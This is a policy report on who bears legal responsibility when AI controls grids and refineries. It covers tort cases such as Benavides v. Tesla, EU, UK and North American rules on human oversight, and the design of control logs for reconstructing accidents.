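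A few activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. This form of strict liability goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. To decide whether it applies, American courts ask, among other things, whether reasonable care could have removed the danger. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the shipping of a toxic chemical, because care could have prevented the leak.

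By the same reasoning, a refinery might escape strict liability for the column fire, since repairing a sensor would have prevented it. But if a company defended itself against a negligence claim by arguing that no amount of care could have prevented the AI's error, its argument would support holding it strictly liable.

### Percentages and shields

When several parties are at fault, most American courts use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose the contractor's losses come to $3 million, and the jury assigns 60% to the refinery company, 30% to the AI's maker, and 10% to the contractor for ignoring a barrier. The contractor bears $300,000. In some states, the refinery company owes $1.8 million and the maker $900,000. In other states, the contractor may collect the whole $2.7 million from either company, which then has to recover the other's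 share. The second rule protects the contractor if one company is bankrupt.

The outcome can also depend on whether the law protects one of them from lawsuits. Workers' compensation pays injured employees' medical costs and part of their lost wages without any proof of fault. In exchange, employees generally cannot sue their employer, though they can still sue the maker of the equipment. Suppose the fire had burned the operator, with the same losses and 70% of the fault assigned to the employer. Florida lets juries assign fault to an employer even when the employee cannot sue it, so the AI's maker would owe only its own 30%. The operator would get workers' compensation, which does not cover pain and suffering, in place of the other 70%. Some states extend this protection to companies that hire contractors, so the burned contractor might face the same problem.

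Electricity customers have even less protection. A utility's tariff, the terms its regulator approves, commonly excludes liability for outages unless the utility was grossly negligent. New York's highest court went further in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985). A tenant had fallen on the unlit stairs of an apartment building during the 1977 blackout. The court held that the utility owed the tenant no duty, because the landlord was its customer for the stair lighting. The judges worried that liability to everyone in a blackout would be crushing.

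In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that sovereign immunity, which normally protects governments, also shielded ERCOT, the state's grid operator, from lawsuits, including claims over the deadly 2021 winter blackouts. If an AI's dispatching error blacked out a large city, losses could reach billions of dollars, and very few people might have a valid claim against anyone.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

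Most court cases about shared control have involved cars. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. On a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, McGee pressed the accelerator, raising the car's speed from its automatic limit of 45 mph to 62 mph. McGee then dropped a phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The impact pushed the SUV into Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

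The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes facts that support both sides. McGee, the driver, had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave about 11 seconds to react at McGee's speed. McGee knew that spotting stop signs was the driver's job. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had shown a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it.

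But the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, and it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of ownership. Each one turned Autopilot off, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had already restored Autopilot this way once on the final trip.

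The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car in the world had all three in 2019, and that McGee alone caused the crash. One of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot.

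The plaintiffs' argument about lockouts seems harder to answer. One of their experts thought a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That change would have needed no new sensors, and Tesla's own records showed how often this driver stopped paying attention.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The award worked out as follows:

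| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides Leon (awards of $35 million and $24 million) | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

Tesla's 33% share applied only to the compensatory damages. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than repay a loss, made up 82% of what Tesla owed, so the 33% figure alone understates its liability.

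The punitive damages are also the easiest part to attack on appeal. Florida caps them at three times the compensation "awarded", and Tesla wants to count only its own share of the compensation. The possible outcomes include:

| If the appeals court decides that | Punitive damages | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| The award is lawful | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| The Florida cap applies to Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
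| The Constitution allows no more than the compensation | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages are due | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 |

If the cap applied to the full $129 million instead, it would be $387 million and would make no difference.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In a brief supporting Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm, argues that punitive damages are wrong when a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, and was less at fault than somebody else. The brief relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. A weakness in the argument about standards is that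 the standard for this type of system assumes the driver is watching the road, and 23 strikeouts are good evidence that this driver often was not.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending after the July briefs. Even if the verdict survives, other courts may have few chances to follow it. Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since losing, according to Electrek (2026). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can file it again.

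The case was unusual because the victims were bystanders, whereas most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were driving the car. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states, because a claimant who is mostly to blame cannot recover. In a state without that bar, the driver would get 33% of the damages. A manufacturer could therefore owe a great deal or nothing for the same defect, depending on whether the victim was a bystander or the driver.

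### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking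 while the software was driving. Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about a second before the impact.

The investigators and the prosecutors treated the parties very differently:

| Party | What the NTSB found | What happened in law |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | The probable cause was failure to watch the road because of a phone | Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
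| Uber | It contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of protection against complacency | A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal liability. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family |
| Arizona | It contributed through weak oversight of testing | No criminal charges |

The prosecution was more than scapegoating, because the NTSB put the driver's inattention first among the causes of the crash. A driver watching the road would have had a realistic chance of stopping or swerving. But Uber had cut its crews from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras. It relied on a lone driver to stay alert after recreating the conditions in which Bainbridge's vigilance studies predict that people will stop paying attention.

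Criminal law partly explains the difference. A charge of negligent homicide fits a driver with a phone much more easily than a series of design decisions by dozens of engineers. Workplace safety laws can avoid this problem because they place the duty directly on the employer. Australian prosecutors used them to convict Esso after Longford without having to prove that any one engineer was guilty.

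### What changes when the human is a plant employee

The column's operator resembles Vasquez more than McGee. McGee chose to buy the car, switch on Autopilot and press the accelerator, whereas an operator does not choose the AI, the number of units to watch or the length of the shift. Following the employer's procedures is also good evidence of reasonable care. On facts like those in *Benavides*, the employer would probably owe the 67% through vicarious liability. The AI's maker could still blame the user, but the user would be another company, with engineers, lawyers and a contract.

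McGee and Vasquez could also have seen the danger through the windscreen, whereas the column's operator had only the false level reading to go by. A jury that blamed a distracted driver for two-thirds of a crash would have less reason to blame a control room operator, and the maker would have a weaker defence if it argued that the human was supposed to be watching.

Vicarious liability covers only compensation, so an operator can still face prosecution. In the Tempe case, the employee was convicted and the company faced the civil claim.

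### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly covers software, including AI and software that runs in the cloud, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software counted as a product.

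A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product might reasonably be used and how any ability to keep learning affects it. The manufacturer remains responsible for as long as it controls the product through updates. If the supplier of the column's AI issued an update in 2029 that made the AI rely on a faulty sensor, the supplier could not defend itself by showing that the 2027 version was safe. It could also be liable for failing to supply an update that safety required. If the refinery substantially modified the AI without the supplier's involvement, perhaps by retraining it for heavy crude, the refinery could become liable as its manufacturer.

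The Directive also makes defects easier to prove, which matters for a system whose workings only its maker can inspect. A claim by the burned contractor might go like this:

1. The contractor presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the fire report and the falling outflow.
2. The court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as the AI's logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets.
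3. If the supplier does not comply, the court presumes that the AI was defective. It also does so if the AI broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which could include one in the EU AI Act, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the contractor has to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. The court then presumes it.
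5. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These steps would not help much if the logs no longer existed, because a supplier can disclose only what it has. But the court might then find the case excessively difficult and move to the fourth step.

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation for their own losses. The contractor could claim for burns and recognised psychological harm, but the refinery company could not claim for lost production. The Directive also excludes damage to property used only for work, such as the column. It therefore leaves most of the cost of an industrial accident to contracts and insurance.

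The European rule also differs from Florida law on third parties. Another party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, although the victim's own fault can. If a court applied this rule to the facts of *Benavides* and found a defect, the manufacturer would owe the victims all of the compensation, not 33%, and would have to seek the driver's share from the driver. The European rule is therefore better for victims than Florida's, but worse for a manufacturer with a small share of the fault.

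A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove negligence in cases involving AI, including cases against companies that use AI made by others. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The contractor would therefore have new help in suing the AI's supplier, but a claim that the refinery had used the AI carelessly would still depend on each country's law.

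### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle part of the question in advance with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for driving offences such as speeding or running a red light. That person must still stay fit to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

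The vehicle can issue a transition demand for the person to take over. It must give them enough time to respond, and their immunity lasts until that time runs out. If nobody responds, the vehicle must deal with the situation safely. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and it is a crime to give them false safety information or withhold safety information from them.

Compensation falls under a separate, earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When a vehicle injures someone while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

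As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it will work. The immunity would not have helped McGee or Vasquez, because it covers only vehicles that need no monitoring, and both were supposed to be monitoring their cars.

### Assigning responsibility first or dividing fault later

A British-style rule for the column might make the AI's supplier responsible for the AI's decisions whenever the plant had approved it to run unwatched. The operator would become responsible only after the AI had requested a handover and allowed enough time for it. In the column fire, the AI never requested a handover, so the operator would be safe from prosecution, and an insurer could pay the contractor without waiting for a trial.

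Dividing fault after the event is much slower. The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal has added more time. The jury gave no reasons for its 67–33 split, so another manufacturer could not tell from it how long a lockout would have been enough. Clear rules would let companies buy insurance and fix designs in advance, and would give operators less reason to fear that an employer or supplier will blame them.

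But a rule made in advance can easily make the wrong party liable. The AI's supplier did not put off repairing the sensor, and a refinery that knew the supplier would pay might care less about maintenance. British law partly avoids this by leaving some duties with the vehicle's user and letting insurers recover their costs. A plant could do the same by keeping the refinery responsible for sensors and repairs. Authorisation would also be harder than for cars, because a regulator can approve one model that thousands of people will drive, whereas every refinery has different equipment, limits and crude oils.

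The British approach seems better for injuries, because the victim can be paid first and the companies can argue about fault afterwards. Comparative fault still has an important advantage for dividing costs between a refinery and its supplier, because it lets a court weigh a neglected sensor, a badly chosen range and an untested update in the same accident.

The British approach is weakest where it separates systems that need monitoring from those that do not. A supplier could avoid responsibility by insisting that an operator keep watching, even if that operator was overseeing eight other units and had no time to respond. A regulator that adopted this approach for plants would have to check, using something like the column's time budget, whether the operator could catch the AI's mistakes before it counted the system as monitored.

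## What do regulators require before an AI may act on critical infrastructure?

In Europe and North America, a company can usually let an AI control grid or plant equipment without a regulator testing or approving the AI first, although nuclear plants are an exception. The rules place duties on the AI's maker and on the company that uses it, and most of the rules rely on a person who can step in. They generally require that this person have the authority to step in and some information, but rarely that the person have enough time to do so.

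### When the EU AI Act applies to a grid or a plant

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for energy and other networks, describes two ways an AI can qualify. It can be part of a product, such as a machine, that an outside body must assess before sale under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It can also qualify by serving one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which include running critical infrastructure.

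For critical infrastructure, Annex III of the EU AI Act covers only AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list oil refineries or chemical plants. According to *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, energy grids are included because a serious disruption could endanger lives.

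The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI that decides which power stations run could meet the second condition. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. The power-station AI might therefore be too essential to qualify. The definition carries more legal weight than the preamble, so the broader reading is probably right, but a supplier would have good reason to argue for the narrower one. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still unfinished when Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reviewed the Act's 2026 amendment.

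That amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties for high-risk systems had been due to start six days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The earlier date therefore applies to grids. A plausible reading of the Act gives these results:

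| What the AI does | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off some customers to stop a grid from collapsing | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Decides which power stations run, to save money | Open to dispute | 2 December 2027, if at all |
| Forecasts next month's demand for planners | Probably not | Not applicable |
| Sets the temperatures in a refinery column | Probably not | 2 August 2028, if it counts as a safety component under Annex I |
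| Triggers the safety shutdown of a pressure vessel | Yes, if the vessel needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

An AI already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A grid company that installed an AI in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from these rules for years. Companies will probably argue over whether retraining an AI changes its design.

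The distillation column's AI would mostly come under older laws on industrial hazards. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to have a safety management system that covers modifications. In the United States, the process safety management standard requires a written review of how a change in technology will affect safety. Operators must also receive training in the change before the plant starts using it. Neither law was designed for AI, but installing the column's AI would very likely count as a change in technology. Raising its ceiling from 365 to 370 °C might need the same review.

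### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this job must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
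- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

If these rules covered the distillation column, its off switch would meet the override requirement but probably not the safe-stop requirement, because the column would keep filling. A compliant design might restore the outflow or reduce the feed.

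Being aware of automation bias may not help much. A warning in the manual might satisfy the law, but the experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that practice with a failing AI would help more.

The maker decides which safeguards to build in and which to leave to the company that uses the AI, called the deployer. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unsigned commentary, points out that a company cannot comply just by writing a procedure that requires somebody to check the output, because the system must also make that check possible.

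Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the data going into the AI, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. A company that left a drifting level sensor unrepaired for six weeks would have trouble showing it had done so. The deployer must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the AI is dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the maker and the authorities.

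The maker of an AI system for critical infrastructure assesses its own compliance before sale, without needing an outside body's approval. Authorities can investigate later, and fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines fall on companies because the control room operator is an employee, not a deployer.

### Logs and proof of oversight

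Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their working life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system is running. The maker and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be long enough for an investigation that starts immediately, but the *Benavides* jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. The maker must also report any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

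Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies the minimum that logs must contain for remote biometric identification, but not for infrastructure. A grid company might therefore record every command the AI sent and still lack the sensor readings or AI version that investigators would need to reproduce a decision.

It is also unclear how a company should prove that its oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist for the column would confirm that it has an off switch and that the operator has taken a course. An experiment would give operators a false level reading in a simulator and count how many stopped the overfilling within 40 minutes. Only the experiment could show that operators usually fail, so a company that assesses itself has a reason to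 prefer the checklist.

### Certified operators and fined companies

NERC's mandatory standards for North American grids put most duties on companies. A company that runs part of the high-voltage grid must staff its control desks with NERC-certified operators, who must pass an exam and keep up with training. The company must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by giving instructions to others. Recipients must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would break the law, damage equipment or endanger people.

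Two standards address problems that FirstEnergy's control room had in 2003. Companies must make sure someone assesses the condition of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and must have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software fails. Such a monitor could detect that an AI alarm tool had stalled, but not that it was ranking alarms badly.

Penalties can exceed $1.5 million a day for each violation. The company registered with NERC pays them, not the human operator, although an operator can lose their certificate for gross or repeated negligence. An AI supplier is usually not registered, so NERC cannot fine it for a faulty product. The EU, by contrast, regulates the supplier directly.

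Operators may not use their formal authority if they fear the consequences. After the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Task Force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. The same fear could stop an operator from overriding an AI that saves the company money.

North American rules require advance review of some automation. A *remedial action scheme* detects predetermined conditions on the grid, such as the loss of two particular lines, and responds automatically, perhaps by disconnecting a power station. Before a company switches one on, the regional reliability coordinator reviews it, and the company has to fix any problems the coordinator finds. Once the scheme is on, no human needs to approve each action.

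The review required for remedial action schemes could be a good model for AI, but it depends on knowing in advance which conditions will trigger an action. A reviewer can check a rule that disconnects a power station when two lines fail. But an AI that learned its behaviour from data may respond to combinations of readings that nobody listed, so a company could argue that the AI is not a remedial action scheme and doesn't need this review.

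### NERC on the final say

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in control rooms recommends that the operator have the final input on actions the AI generates. It explicitly leaves open how to allocate risk when the AI is wrong. The paper is advice, so ignoring it does not in itself break a standard.

An engineering body can reasonably avoid ruling on liability, which depends on contracts and courts, but this fits awkwardly with recommending that operators take the last step in every decision. After an accident, a utility that has adopted only the recommendation can point to the operator's approval, and so can the supplier. Under the mandatory standards, the utility would still pay any penalty, but the standards do not settle whether it can recover its losses from the supplier or discipline the operator.

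"Final input" could also describe very different jobs. An operator might have ten minutes and a separate set of measurements, or only 30 seconds and an approval button. NERC's recommendation would help operators more if it specified when a utility may count an approval as a real decision.

### New York's inventory of AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to disclose how they use AI. They must file reports twice a year, with the first due within 60 days, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

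New York's order requires utilities to provide "a complete inventory" of their uses of AI, along with their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, Utility Dive). The order defines AI broadly enough to cover systems that only make predictions or recommendations, such as tools that rank alarms.

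The commission admitted that it was unclear how widely the state's utilities used AI. The known examples are fairly modest. Consolidated Edison uses AI for customer service and inspections, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data for managing vegetation near its equipment. Beyond these examples, the regulators worried about invented outputs, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", meaning that a system may break down when conditions change.

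The reports must also state the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The model type alone does not show how much control the AI has, since a classical model could forecast demand or open a breaker. Requiring utilities to state, for each use, who decides, who acts and how long a person has to object would help more.

As reported, the order makes utilities disclose their AI but neither requires an operator's approval nor bans any use. The order could still matter after an accident, because a utility that had told the commission that operators reviewed every AI action would have to show that they had time to do so.

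### The joint guidance on operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance on using AI in the equipment and software that control physical processes. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, published it in December 2025 with other American federal agencies and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

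Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," which means protecting people and property from physical harm. This rules out blaming the AI, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot, but "humans" could mean the operator, the plant manager or the supplier's engineers. The guidance tells infrastructure companies to agree on roles with the AI's maker, the control system's supplier and any firm that connects the two, but it does not propose how to divide those roles.

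Some companies have already decided in general terms what to automate and what to leave to people. Utility Dive reported that Tami Wilson, the chief financial officer of Santee Cooper, wants to "automate the routine" but leave accountability and risk management with human operators. If those operators are the staff at the control desks, they could be held accountable for decisions they no longer make.

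The guidance recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because trouble can escalate before operators notice. If an AI does change how equipment is controlled, a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor should bring in a person. The guidance also recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. This advice directly addresses the fault in the distillation column case, where the operator's screen showed no such evidence.

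CISA and ASD's ACSC also want companies to maintain their operators' manual skills and be able to return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control. They advise setting performance limits below which the plant stops using the AI. Logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, which would help investigators determine who or what moved a valve. Suppliers that find signs an AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately should warn their customers.

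The agencies' strongest statement about a particular technology is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". These models can invent facts, and their makers usually build some randomness into the output. The agencies expect companies to use them mostly on business networks, away from the equipment. California's grid operator is testing generative AI for planning outages, which is closer to the control room, but people still carry out the plan.

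The advice gives less detail about AI that acts. Its detailed example of monitoring is a system that recommends maintenance and can only read the plant's data. The agencies also acknowledge that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern ordinary computer systems, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for physical plants.

### Do the rules give operators what they need?

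An operator who has a duty to stop a bad decision needs time, information and authority. The rules provide them unevenly:

| Rules | Time | Information | Authority | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No minimum, though oversight must be effective | The operator must be able to understand and interpret the AI | The operator must be able to override and stop the AI | Binding for grids from December 2027 |
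| NERC standards | An assessment of the grid every 30 minutes, but no minimum time to check an AI's action | A warning when alarm software fails | The company must act, through certified staff | Binding now |
| Joint guidance | Added points at which a person can intervene | Other sensors, and logs of the AI's inputs and outputs | Control over when AI features are on or off | Voluntary |
| New York's order | None reported | Utilities inform the commission, not necessarily their operators | None reported | Binding duty to report |

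None of them requires a calculation like the column's time budget. A European regulator could reasonably infer such a requirement from the word "effectively", because nobody can effectively oversee a process that will fail before they can diagnose the problem. But a company could argue that a stop button and a trained operator are enough, and no court has yet ruled on this.

The joint guidance best addresses the information operators need because it recommends evidence from outside the AI, whereas Article 14 concentrates on understanding the AI itself. An operator who understood the column's AI perfectly would know that it was cutting the outflow because the level reading was low, but not that the reading was wrong.

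Authority is a harder condition to meet than it looks, because a rule can only grant it formally. McClune (2026), in the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system while "the systems penalize exactly that person", and that nobody explains how to meet or enforce the requirement. The claim about penalties seems plausible for plants, where overrides cost money. A company could reduce the problem by promising not to punish overrides made in good faith and by recording whether managers question overrides more often than approvals.

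### Should a person have to make the decision?

The best argument for requiring a human decision is that people may know something the AI does not. A supervisor might see a contractor working under the relief valve when the column's AI has no way to detect anyone there. Making these decisions also keeps operators in practice. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the OECD's view that oversight can prevent harm from misuse and from using an AI outside its intended purpose. For example, an operator might notice that the refinery has started processing a heavy crude that the AI was not trained to handle.

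Accountability is another argument for human approval. If a grid company deliberately cuts power to a district, residents may reasonably want to hear from a person who weighed the alternatives. The argument holds only if the person actually weighed them, since someone who clicked "accept" after three seconds could tell residents no more about the decision than they could learn from the log.

There is some evidence that human oversight works, although critics doubt it. In a flying experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with a computer aid caught more than half of the events the aid missed, though they did much worse than people without one. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in objecting that the Act relies on oversight when there is no evidence that it works.

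Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the ways the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The policies covered government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices, where the right answer is often disputed. Oversight may work better in a plant, where an operator with a second sensor can check whether a column is overfilling.

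A universal requirement for human approval is harder to justify when actions must be fast. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended automatic switching of Spain's shunt reactors because manual switching had been too slow. Requiring an operator to approve each switch would have kept the delay the panel was trying to remove.

In a common method called layer of protection analysis, process safety engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces the risk of an accident by at most a factor of ten, and only if the operator has enough time to respond. A regulator could likewise treat human approval of an AI's decisions as a modest safeguard that requires others in addition to it.

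A better rule would require a human decision only when a person has time to check, has evidence that does not depend on the AI, and can safely wait. Bringing a new crude oil into the column meets all three conditions. Article 14 allows for this rule because it makes oversight depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. NERC's recommendation that operators have the final input is harder to reconcile with this rule, unless NERC counts setting the AI's limits in advance as input.

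For decisions made too fast for an operator to judge, regulators could require an advance review like the one for remedial action schemes. Reviewers could not check every condition an AI might respond to, but they could approve limits on its actions, test it on a simulator with faulty sensors, and confirm that the equipment returns to a safe state when the AI stops. The company would then need permission to widen those limits, and the operator would not have to approve these fast actions.

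## How can the degree of AI control be monitored in operation?

The limits that a regulator or safety engineer approves determine what an AI may do to a column or a grid, but how much the AI actually controls can change as operators get used to it, take on more units or lose practice. To track these changes and reconstruct accidents, a plant needs a control log, a time-stamped record of who could act, who did act, and what each party knew.

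Most plants already store sensor readings, valve positions and alarms in a database called a historian. If a distillation column's outflow setpoint falls by 1% at 2:00 a.m., the historian will record the change, but it may not record whether the AI sent the new value, an operator typed it in on the AI's advice, or an operator chose it alone.

### What a control log must hold

To work out who controlled the column at a given minute, an investigator needs:

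- the mode, meaning who could act on each function and who could overrule them
- the sensor readings the AI received
- what the AI proposed or did
- what the operator's screen showed at the time
- what the operator did in response, and when
- the command that finally reached the equipment
- every change to the AI's limits, with the old value, the new value and the name of whoever approved it
- the exact version of the AI.

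Plants are probably most likely to leave what the operator saw out of their logs. Without that record, investigators may judge the operator by information that was in the computer but never on the screen. Recording which pages were open and what values they displayed would usually be enough, and would not require a camera.

The log matters even when the AI only advises. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a control-room assistant for the CERN physics laboratory that would compare every command the operators issue with the AI's recommendation. At the column, the same comparison would show if an operator enters 362 °C every time the AI suggests it.

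NERC's white paper advises utilities to use version control and to track data lineage, the path of data from its source to each model that used it. Model versions can change quickly. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes AI controllers in car factories that retrained an average of 3.2 times per product per quarter. Since 78% of the retrained models passed testing, a single product could go through about ten model versions a year.

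Storage needs are too small to justify leaving out the readings. The crude unit at Kawasaki has 930 sensors, and storing one eight-byte reading from each every minute would take about 4 gigabytes a year.

### A column upset with and without the log

Suppose the refinery has adopted the control profile, which lets the AI cut the column's outflow by at most 10% in any hour without approval. One night the level sensor drifts and the column overfills anyway. The details are invented:

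| Time | What the historian shows | What the control log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Three days earlier | Nothing | A supervisor raised the AI's hourly limit from 10% to 40%, without the required second signature |
| 2:00 | The outflow setpoint starts to fall by 1% a minute | The AI is making the cuts because the level reading is low |
| 2:14 | Nothing | The operator opens the column's page for 20 seconds. It shows a low level and no flow trend |
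| 2:18 | An alarm on another unit | The operator switches to that unit's pages |
| 2:25 | Nothing | The AI reports a mismatch between inflow and outflow, on a page that nobody has open |
| 2:33 | The AI goes off and the outflow stops falling | The operator pressed the switch |
| 2:42 | The relief valve opens | The operator has been in sole control for nine minutes |

The control log indicates that the old limit would have stopped the AI at about 2:10, that the level display was consistent with the AI's actions, and that the only useful warning was out of sight. By 2:33 the operator needed about 15 minutes to diagnose and correct the fault but had only nine. With the historian data alone, an employer could argue that the operator neglected the column for half an hour, switched off the AI and then let the column overflow.

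A log that recorded only the mode could be worse than none, because it would show the operator in charge at the moment of the overflow. But the full log doesn't entirely clear the operator, because an investigator could still ask why the operator looked at the column for only 20 seconds and what led to the decision to switch off the AI.

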